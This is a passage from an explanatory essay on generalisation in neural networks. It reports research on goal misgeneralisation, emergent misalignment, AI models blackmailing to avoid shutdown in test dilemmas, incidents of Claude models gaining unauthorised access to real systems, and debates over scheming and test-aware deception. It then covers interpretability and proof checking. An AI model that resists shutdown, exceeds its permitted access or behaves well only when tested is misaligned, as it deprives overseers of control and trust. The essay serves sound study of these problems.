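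Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralisation for a system that stays competent in new conditions but acts as if it had a different goal from the one its builders rewarded. They distinguish this from a capability failure, in which the system does nothing sensible. To tell the two apart, they calculate how probable the system's path would be if it came from an agent with some goal, and how probable if it came from a fixed set of reactions. In a small grid world, a policy that always walked to the goal's old position had a 99.99% probability of being an agent, compared with 7% for a policy that knew one memorised route and otherwise wandered at random. The calculation requires a list of possible goals and quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

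An ordinary test score can hide the problem, because an agent that runs to the right will often hit the coin by accident. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, a baseline agent got the coin 55.5% of the time. The normally trained agent did 3.63 percentage points better, perhaps only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. Someone who saw only its score of about 59% might conclude that it was trying to get the coin but often failed.

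### What the agents learned instead

The CoinRun network has two outputs. The "actor" chooses the next move, and the "critic" estimates how much reward is still to come. Training uses these estimates to improve the actor. Langosco and colleagues checked the critic on 950 images from the game. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them.

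The researchers then changed the game so that the character could pass through the end wall. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor kept going right and passed through it all 114 times it got there. The critic had learned to value the wall, while the actor had learned to move right, and the builders intended neither. This happened even though both learned from the same rewards and share most of their layers.

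The researchers found similar results in other games.

| Game | Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with a line | Reward for reaching a yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Usually chose the gem (89% of 102 trials) |
| Keys and chests | Reward for opening chests, with twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

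It is debatable whether the agent in the second maze made a mistake, because the training data do not show whether colour or shape matters. In the third game the agent was clearly wrong, since half of the keys were useless. During training, though, keys were scarce and every one could open a chest, so an agent that concentrated on keys did well. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a substitute goal when it is easier to learn than the real one, because it depends on simpler features or because the agent makes progress towards it more often.

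More varied training can solve the problem. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the CoinRun training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that spreading the coins evenly over the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to learn to find coins anywhere. The maze agent needed more variation. It kept using location as a guide until the cheese could appear anywhere in a quite large region around the corner.

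The original 100,000 levels already varied, but only in layout. To fix the agent, somebody had to notice that the coin never moved. A feature that never varies in training is easy to spot in a game with one coin, but much harder to spot when the goal is for a language model to behave well in any conversation.

### Bad code and bad conduct

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task can change its behaviour on subjects that were not in the fine-tuning data. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on conversations in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but also gave toxic and harmful answers to general questions. The effect, called emergent misalignment, was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming.

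Training on secure code did not have this effect. Neither did training on insecure code presented as educational, so insecure code alone cannot explain the effect. What the examples implied about the assistant's intentions seems to have mattered more.

The harmful examples fit at least two policies: writing insecure code while otherwise behaving as before, and behaving badly in general. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues investigated why training produces the second. They were able to train a model to misbehave in only one narrow way, but they had to penalise changes to its answers on other subjects. The general policy fitted the training data better for a given size of change to the weights, and its fit worsened less when the researchers altered the weights slightly.

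In the experiment on addition modulo 113, training that favoured small weights produced a general rule that worked on new sums. In emergent misalignment, a similar bias towards general solutions is a problem for the builders, because the model's misconduct spreads beyond code.

### Which good behaviour carries over?

If bad examples can have broad effects, good ones might too. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that models from several companies sometimes did serious harm in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of training this behaviour out of older Claude models. They mainly measured the average rate of misconduct on three tests, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

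The researchers first had Claude generate dilemmas similar to the tests, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not take the harmful option, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. This had surprisingly little effect. Training on new answers in which the assistant also discussed its ethical reasons worked much better. Finally, they tried conversations in which the user faces a dilemma and the assistant only gives advice.

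| Training data | Amount of text | Misconduct on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, harmless choices | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, harmless choices with ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

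The models in the last two rows have the same score, but they did not behave equally well elsewhere. The model trained on advice had the best overall result on a broader automated assessment. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not reduce misconduct on separate measures like this one. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained partly on such dilemmas, almost never used blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas.

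A model can pass the three tests by following a general ethical rule or by recognising a certain kind of story and declining the harmful option. Training on similar stories rewards both approaches. Kutasov and colleagues call this training risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect without doing much to reduce it in general.

The researchers believe the advice worked because it taught the model reasons as well as actions. The best evidence comes from an experiment that left out the last step of producing the data, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why). Without this step, the rate of misconduct was 19% instead of about 1%.

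Training on documents about the constitution, combined with stories about AI systems that behave well, also helped. In one experiment it cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that when safety training does not cover a situation, a model reverts to the AI behaviour it learned from its original training text, probably from science fiction. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

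These results are encouraging, but they come from one company's models, mostly its smaller ones, and the researchers say they do not fully understand why some of the methods work. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less successful attempt. Training a model on documents about badly behaved AI systems made it behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. On more realistic tests, it made little difference whether the documents described good or bad behaviour. The results may differ because the reinforcement learning in the Claude experiments was aimed at harmlessness and so reinforced what the documents had taught.

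Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic write that their methods are not enough on their own to align a model, and that their audits cannot yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests they had been told were simulated. The company concluded that the models had tended to discount evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Its checks before release had not revealed a risk of misconduct this serious. They had never included an exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution.

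### Are there more bad policies than good ones?

In the cases so far, testing the right situation revealed the misconduct. Some researchers worry that a model could have a goal other than behaving well, understand that it is in training, and behave well to avoid being changed before it can pursue that goal. This is called scheming or deceptive alignment.

In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Evan Hubinger points out that a schemer and a model with good motives would behave identically in training, so which one training produces depends on its inductive bias. He compares this with a network that learns to separate blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another. The network could learn to go by colour or by shape, but he says that when the colours are swapped, it always goes by colour.

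Hubinger considers two views of that inductive bias. In the first, small chance differences early in training determine what a network learns, as with the hundred BERT networks that treated word order differently. In the second, training reliably finds the simplest solution. He leans slightly towards the second, but argues that scheming is likely under both.

Much of the case for expecting schemers rests on a counting argument, which Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, sets out and examines. It goes roughly like this:

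1. A model that is not a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn a high reward in training.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because good behaviour in training serves all of them.
3. So there are more possible schemers than non-schemers that earn a high reward.
4. Other things being equal, training will therefore probably produce a schemer.

Carlsmith prefers a "hazy" version of the argument. Its claim is only that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone explains why training would avoid it. He admits this is "not especially principled".

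Belrose and Pope (2024) reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot generalise. A network that generalises has to give specific answers on new inputs, while one that has only memorised its training data can give any answers. There are therefore far more functions of the second kind, so by that reasoning training should nearly always find one of them.

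One example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 sums. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible answers. The number of functions that fit the 992 examples has about 430 million digits, and almost all of those functions get nearly all the remaining sums wrong. Yet networks trained on this problem generalise to new sums.

A network can also learn a function that does well on the training data and badly on other data. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained networks to do this. Those networks scored below 53% on a test where guessing would score 50%, while networks trained in the ordinary way scored 98.5%. Many of the bad solutions lay close to the good one in the space of weights, but ordinary training did not end up at any of them.

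*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) traces the mistake to the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility equal probability when there is no reason to favour one. The answer then depends on how we divide up the possibilities. The paper illustrates this with a puzzle by the mathematician Joseph Bertrand, in which a triangle with equal sides has its corners on a circle and a line is drawn across the circle at random. The probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if its two ends are random points on the circle. It is 1/2 if the line crosses a radius at a right angle, at a random distance from the centre, and 1/4 if its midpoint is a random point inside the circle.

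Belrose and Pope also doubt that a trained network has a separate part that stores its goal and could store any other goal just as easily. They think that describing a network as having goals is a way of summarising its patterns of behaviour, which training shapes directly. They put the probability that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

### Counting weights instead of functions

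Hubinger replies that we should count programs or settings of the weights, not functions. Suppose a program has 20 bits of space. If a function needs only 8 of them, the other 12 can take any value, so 4,096 programs compute it. A function that needs all 20 bits has only one program. This count favours simple functions and correctly predicts that networks often generalise.

In the three-bit network, the shares of OR and parity depend on what we count. They are equal if we count the functions that fit the labels, but OR's share is about 45 times parity's if we count the settings of the weights.

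This reply answers the comparison with memorisation, but it makes the original argument harder to complete. Somebody now has to show that schemers take up a larger share of the possible weight settings than well-motivated models do, not just that schemers could have many different goals. Nobody knows how to measure either share for a large network.

There are informal simplicity arguments both for and against expecting training to produce a schemer. One reader of Belrose and Pope's essay argued that a schemer's goal could be very simple to specify, because almost any goal would do and the details could be left to chance. The reader acknowledged that deception requires extra computation, since the model must track both the truth and its lie. Belrose and Pope add that networks prefer functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, while a schemer must change its behaviour sharply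 in response to subtle clues that it could escape. The experiments on parity support the general preference, but they used strings of bits and small networks, so they are weak evidence about the motives of a large language model.

Both sides of the debate also cite CoinRun, a game in which agents learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. Another reader pointed out that moving the coin in a few per cent of the levels fixed this, although countless strange policies would have fitted those levels too. That is a good reason to doubt that training picks at random among the policies that fit. But CoinRun agents have no representation of being in training. More varied levels exposed the policy of running to the right because it failed on some of them, whereas a system that was good at hiding its aims would behave well on every level its builders could devise.

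Carlsmith accepts that counting would have made people too worried about memorisation, but he does not think this settles the question of scheming. He imagines a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know only that Bob ate at one of them, we can reasonably guess that he ate Chinese food. Learning that Bob recently played golf, even though the town has far more cinemas than golf courses, should not change that guess much. Evidence about Bob's taste in food would change it, and this corresponds to evidence about how training treats schemers in particular.

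The dispute was still going on in May 2026, when *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* took a middle position. It accepts that counting gives some evidence, but less the further the method of counting is from how real systems are trained. One critic answered that friendly goals would be a tiny fraction of the possibilities on almost any reasonable way of counting. The author replied by analogy that, of all the DNA sequences that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, perhaps only a tiny fraction would give it legs, but natural selection has repeatedly produced legs.

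Belrose and Pope are right that we can learn little about what training selects by counting functions. But their own estimate of 0.1% does not follow, because it requires confidence that training is biased against schemers, and there is little evidence for that. Counting does show that a system with bad motives can still behave well in training.

### When simplicity favours the wrong policy

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that a strong bias towards simple solutions can itself favour solutions nobody wants. If the intended policy is complicated and a simpler one does almost as well in training, the ideal learner of singular learning theory can favour the simpler one.

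A learner can favour the wrong policy even when the training data contain evidence against it, which the CoinRun training levels did not. Suppose an honest policy and a policy of telling people what they want to hear agree on nearly all the training examples, but the honest one is more complex. If the gap in complexity is the same as in the earlier numerical example, but the policies disagree so rarely that the difference in loss is 100 times smaller, the learner favours the flattering policy until it has seen about 6.3 million examples, instead of 42,600.

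The numbers are only an illustration, since nobody has measured how complex honesty or flattery is in a network, and gradient descent may not follow the ideal learner's rule. But the calculation suggests that builders could add examples on which the two policies disagree, which directly increases the difference in loss. Adding more examples of the same kind helps slowly. If examples of disagreement became 100 times as common, the threshold would fall back to about 42,600.

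## How can builders check which function they have, or make it matter less?

Builders can test a trained system on new inputs, study the network's weights and internal activity, or check each output before anyone relies on it. Testing gives a numerical guarantee, but only for inputs like the ones tested. Studying the network could in principle cover every input, but it has so far explained only parts of large networks. Checking outputs works without any knowledge of the network, but only if somebody can define a correct output exactly. Labels for intermediate steps, and training that carries over to new situations, can make the right function more likely, but neither shows whether the system has learned it.

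### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of inputs, and its builders test it on n inputs drawn independently at random. The probability that they see no failures is (1 − p)^n. To find the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance, set

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so that n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. If the failure rate were higher than 3/n, n trials would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the builders can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.1%. One failure in 3,000 trials would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

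This guarantee is weak when failures do serious harm. At a failure rate of 0.1%, a system that handles a million requests a day would fail on 1,000 of them. The builders would need three million trials without a failure to bring the limit down to one in a million.

The derivation also assumes that later inputs come from the same source as the tests. Suppose the builders want parity but have a network that computes OR on three-bit strings. If they draw tests uniformly at random from all eight strings, the network gets three of the eight wrong and has only a 0.9% chance of passing ten tests. If they draw tests only from the four training strings, it passes every time, and even 3,000 tests without an error give no information about its output on 011, which is not one of the four.

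A correct bound on a system's failure rate can still mislead if the test inputs differ from those the system will meet in use. The parity networks that learned shortcuts failed on strings with unusual numbers of 1s, which random tests almost never include. A network that got every 100-bit string with 75 or more 1s wrong and the rest right would pass 3,000 random tests more than 99.9% of the time. Its failure rate on random strings would be far below 0.1%, but it would be useless to someone whose strings usually had 75 or more 1s. The problem is worse if a system can detect when it is being tested, because it could then pass every test and still behave differently in use.

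### Right once or right every time

The trials must also be independent, which repeated attempts at the same question are not. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture aren't steaming. The questions form 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

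The five best models got 96% to 98% of single tries right. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would get all 16 tries right if it tried each of the four questions in a family four times. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure. The table shows the best model and two others.

| Model | Single try | All four tries at one question | All 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
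| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were random, it would get all four tries at a question right about 91% of the time. Its actual rate was 97.5%, because it mostly failed the same questions every time. Asking 500 questions six times each gives 3,000 trials, but for a model like this, the n in the 3/n rule should be closer to 500, which puts the upper limit on the error rate at 0.6%.

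Success on one question was also limited evidence of success on its close variants. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Models failed that variant in 78 of 108 attempts, and they failed the other three questions 11 times in total. In 8% of wrong answers, the model had solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of reading the detail that had changed. A rule that works for the usual version of a puzzle does well on most tests, as did the shared-word rule that the hundred BERT networks learned.

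Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so these scores do not estimate error rates in everyday use. People working without tools and given a single try correctly answered 91% of the original questions, one from each family, so the best models were more accurate than a typical person even on these questions.

### Showing that a network runs an algorithm

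Tests show a function's outputs for only some inputs, but the weights determine its output for every input, so builders can learn more by examining the weights. To show that a network runs a particular algorithm, researchers usually start by looking for the algorithm's intermediate results among the network's internal numbers. Finding them is not enough, because a network may contain information that it does not use. Researchers also need to work out from the weights how one step produces the next, and check that changing an internal number changes the output as the algorithm predicts. Finally, they have to show that the parts they have identified reproduce the network's behaviour without the rest of the network. The work on addition modulo 113 came close to this standard, but the network was small and had one narrow task.

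In the three-bit network, the second unit computes max(s − 1, 0), where s is the number of 1s. Switching this unit off on the string 011 raises the output from 1 to 2 in the OR network and from 0 to 2 in the parity network, as the two formulas predict. On the four training strings, the unit already outputs 0, so switching it off changes nothing. A researcher who tested only those strings would conclude that the unit did not matter.

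Experiments inside a network can therefore miss the same things as ordinary tests. Reading the weights avoids this, because the first layer and the three numbers a, b and c determine the output on all eight strings. But nobody can do this calculation by hand for a network with billions of weights, so researchers need larger units that they can understand.

### How much can single neurons explain?

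Neurons, the units of the small ordinary network in each transformer layer, are the obvious candidates. Anthropic (2023) argued that they are not a natural unit for people to understand, because many respond to mixtures of unrelated inputs. In the best-known example, a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Much of the field turned to training a second network to sort the first one's activity into cleaner features, and studied those instead.

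In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that this detour is mostly unnecessary. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire and helped find some of the original examples, now thinks that researchers misread them. In preliminary audits of the open language model Qwen3-32B, which treated each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, roughly 90% of these halves had one main job. Another 7% had two related jobs, and researchers could not yet explain 2% to 4%. Some apparent mixtures make sense given how the neuron developed. For instance, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

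A description of a neuron is more convincing if it predicts what the neuron does. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) gave written descriptions of neurons in a related model to a second model. Using the descriptions, the second model was 95% accurate at telling random text from passages that made a neuron fire. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activity with values simulated from the description, which repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair.

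In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study done at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what makes neurons fire and what they contribute to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama model adds the word "John" in two unrelated contexts, when the text is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about the writer of John's Gospel. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This measurement differs from Cammarata's, since a neuron could do different jobs on different occasions without ever doing two at once. Together, the two results still make a good case that neurons in current language models are much easier to understand than researchers believed in 2023.

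The case is weaker for other kinds of network. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an older image network, combinations of neurons gave explanations that were more complete and easier to understand than those from single neurons.

### From the parts to the whole function

Even perfect descriptions of what makes each neuron fire would not be enough to identify the function. For instance, the OR and parity versions of the three-bit network have identical units. Researchers would have to describe the connections as exactly as the neurons, then work out what thousands of them do together.

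The number of parts also grows with the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep active on each token to leave their predictions almost unchanged. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. With more neurons to describe, small errors in the descriptions can add up. If an explanation relied on 1,000 neurons and each description had an independent 99.9% chance of being right, all 1,000 would be right only 37% of the time. Researchers also check descriptions on samples of text, so they may miss what a neuron does on a rare input.

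Partial understanding is still useful. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. It also reports that most of the tested methods for making a model forget hazardous knowledge appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A model treated this way could pass a test by failing to answer hazardous questions while the answers were still in its weights. However, neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained for the purpose.

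Two leading research teams have put less weight on explaining whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced in December 2025 that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure practical progress. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. One reason was urgency. A model's written reasoning partly shows outsiders how it reached an answer, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down.

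### Could one program check all the others?

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, limits how well a program could check a large network that people cannot read. No program can read an arbitrary program and always decide correctly whether that program computes the parity function. The same is true of any other property that some computable functions have and others lack.

The proof relies on Turing's result that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever finish. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program computes parity. To find out whether a program Q finishes, someone could write a new program that runs Q, ignores the result, and then computes the parity of its own input. This new program computes parity if Q finishes, but never gives an answer if Q runs forever. Running the checker on it would therefore show whether Q finishes. This would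 work for any program Q, which contradicts Turing's result.

The theorem rules out a single procedure that works for every program, but it still allows proofs about what particular programs do. For example, the two-state parity machine from the first section is in state B exactly when it has read an odd number of 1s. This is true at the start, when the machine is in state A and has read no 1s. Reading a 0 changes neither the state nor the count of 1s, and reading a 1 switches the state and changes the count from even to odd or back, so the claim stays true after every bit. This argument covers strings of every length, which no finite number of tests could do.

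A single pass through a network on inputs of fixed size always finishes, so Rice's theorem does not apply, and builders could in principle test every input. The three-bit network has only eight possible inputs, but a network that reads pictures of 784 black or white pixels has about 10^236, too many to test in practice. The parity machine is easy to verify because its structure matches the explanation of why it works. Engineers can write ordinary software so that it is easy to prove correct, but gradient descent does not arrange weights to make a proof easy.

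### Checking the output instead

Sometimes builders do not need to know which function produced an answer, because they can check the answer. For example, people can write mathematical statements and proofs in the programming language Lean precisely enough for a computer to check them. Lean's checker accepts a proof only if each step follows by fixed rules from the definitions, the axioms and earlier steps. If a network produces an invalid proof, the checker rejects it, whatever the network has learned and however persuasive the proof looks.

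The disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture in November 2026 is a good example. The conjecture is about polytopes, shapes with flat sides in any number of dimensions. A polytope's diameter is the largest number of edges anyone needs to follow to get from one corner to another. In 1957 Warren Hirsch proposed that the diameter is never more than n − d, where n is the number of flat sides and d the number of dimensions. A cube has six sides and three dimensions, and its diameter is three. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, with a diameter of about 1.05(n − d). Mathematicians then asked whether some polynomial in n and d always limits the diameter, which is the polynomial Hirsch conjecture.

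Kalai (2026) recounts in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* that he led an open online collaboration in 2010 to try to settle the conjecture. On November 24, OpenAI released an internal AI model's disproof, which constructs polytopes whose diameter grows faster than any polynomial. Huiberts, a researcher in the field, wrote in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that she had not looked at the proof but believed the result because it came with a Lean certificate.

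No one could have confirmed the result by testing examples, because the polytopes are too large. Huiberts reports an AI's estimate that the smallest one in the construction has 10^(10^19) dimensions. Checking the proof did not require knowledge of the model either. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* that OpenAI has not disclosed what it asked the model to do, how much computation the work took, or how much people steered it. Those facts would help someone judge the model's ability, but they do not affect whether the proof is valid.

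A checker also makes an unreliable system more useful. Suppose only one in 1,000 of a model's attempted proofs is valid. With 3,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one valid proof is 95%, by the same arithmetic as the 3/n rule. The checker rejects the invalid proofs, so the model's failure rate affects how many attempts are needed but not whether an accepted proof is valid.

### Who states what counts as correct?

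The guarantee covers only the statement that Lean checked. In December 2026 OpenAI released a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, showing that a space can have the topology of a four-dimensional sphere without matching it smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the formal theorem establishes that at least one such space exists. The accompanying papers argue that there are infinitely many, but the theorem does not cover that result, so mathematicians have to examine it separately. Readers also have to check that a formal proof uses only standard axioms and contains no admitted steps, which are gaps that Lean lets an author leave open.

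A formal statement can repeat the original ambiguity. Suppose the builders ask for a program and a proof that it outputs 0 on strings with no 1s and 1 on strings with exactly one 1. A program for OR satisfies this statement, so the proof checker Lean would correctly accept the proof even if the builders wanted parity. To get parity, they would have to require an output of 1 exactly when the number of 1s is odd. That requirement fits on one line, but nobody has a formal definition of a picture of a seven, let alone of honest advice or a fair summary.

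Builders can enforce narrower requirements, such as letting a program write files only in one folder. The operating system can block writes anywhere else, whatever function the network computes. This makes some mistakes impossible, but permitted actions can still be bad, as when a system allowed to send email sends a misleading one.

Where nobody can write an exact definition, builders often use another model as the judge. Kelly and colleagues did this even for questions with short, definite answers. When a different model reviewed the answers the judge had marked wrong, it flagged about 3% as possibly correct or defensible. That error rate hardly affects an exam score. But the judge is also a trained network, so its builders have to find out which function it computes. For honesty or fairness, they have no answer key to compare it with.
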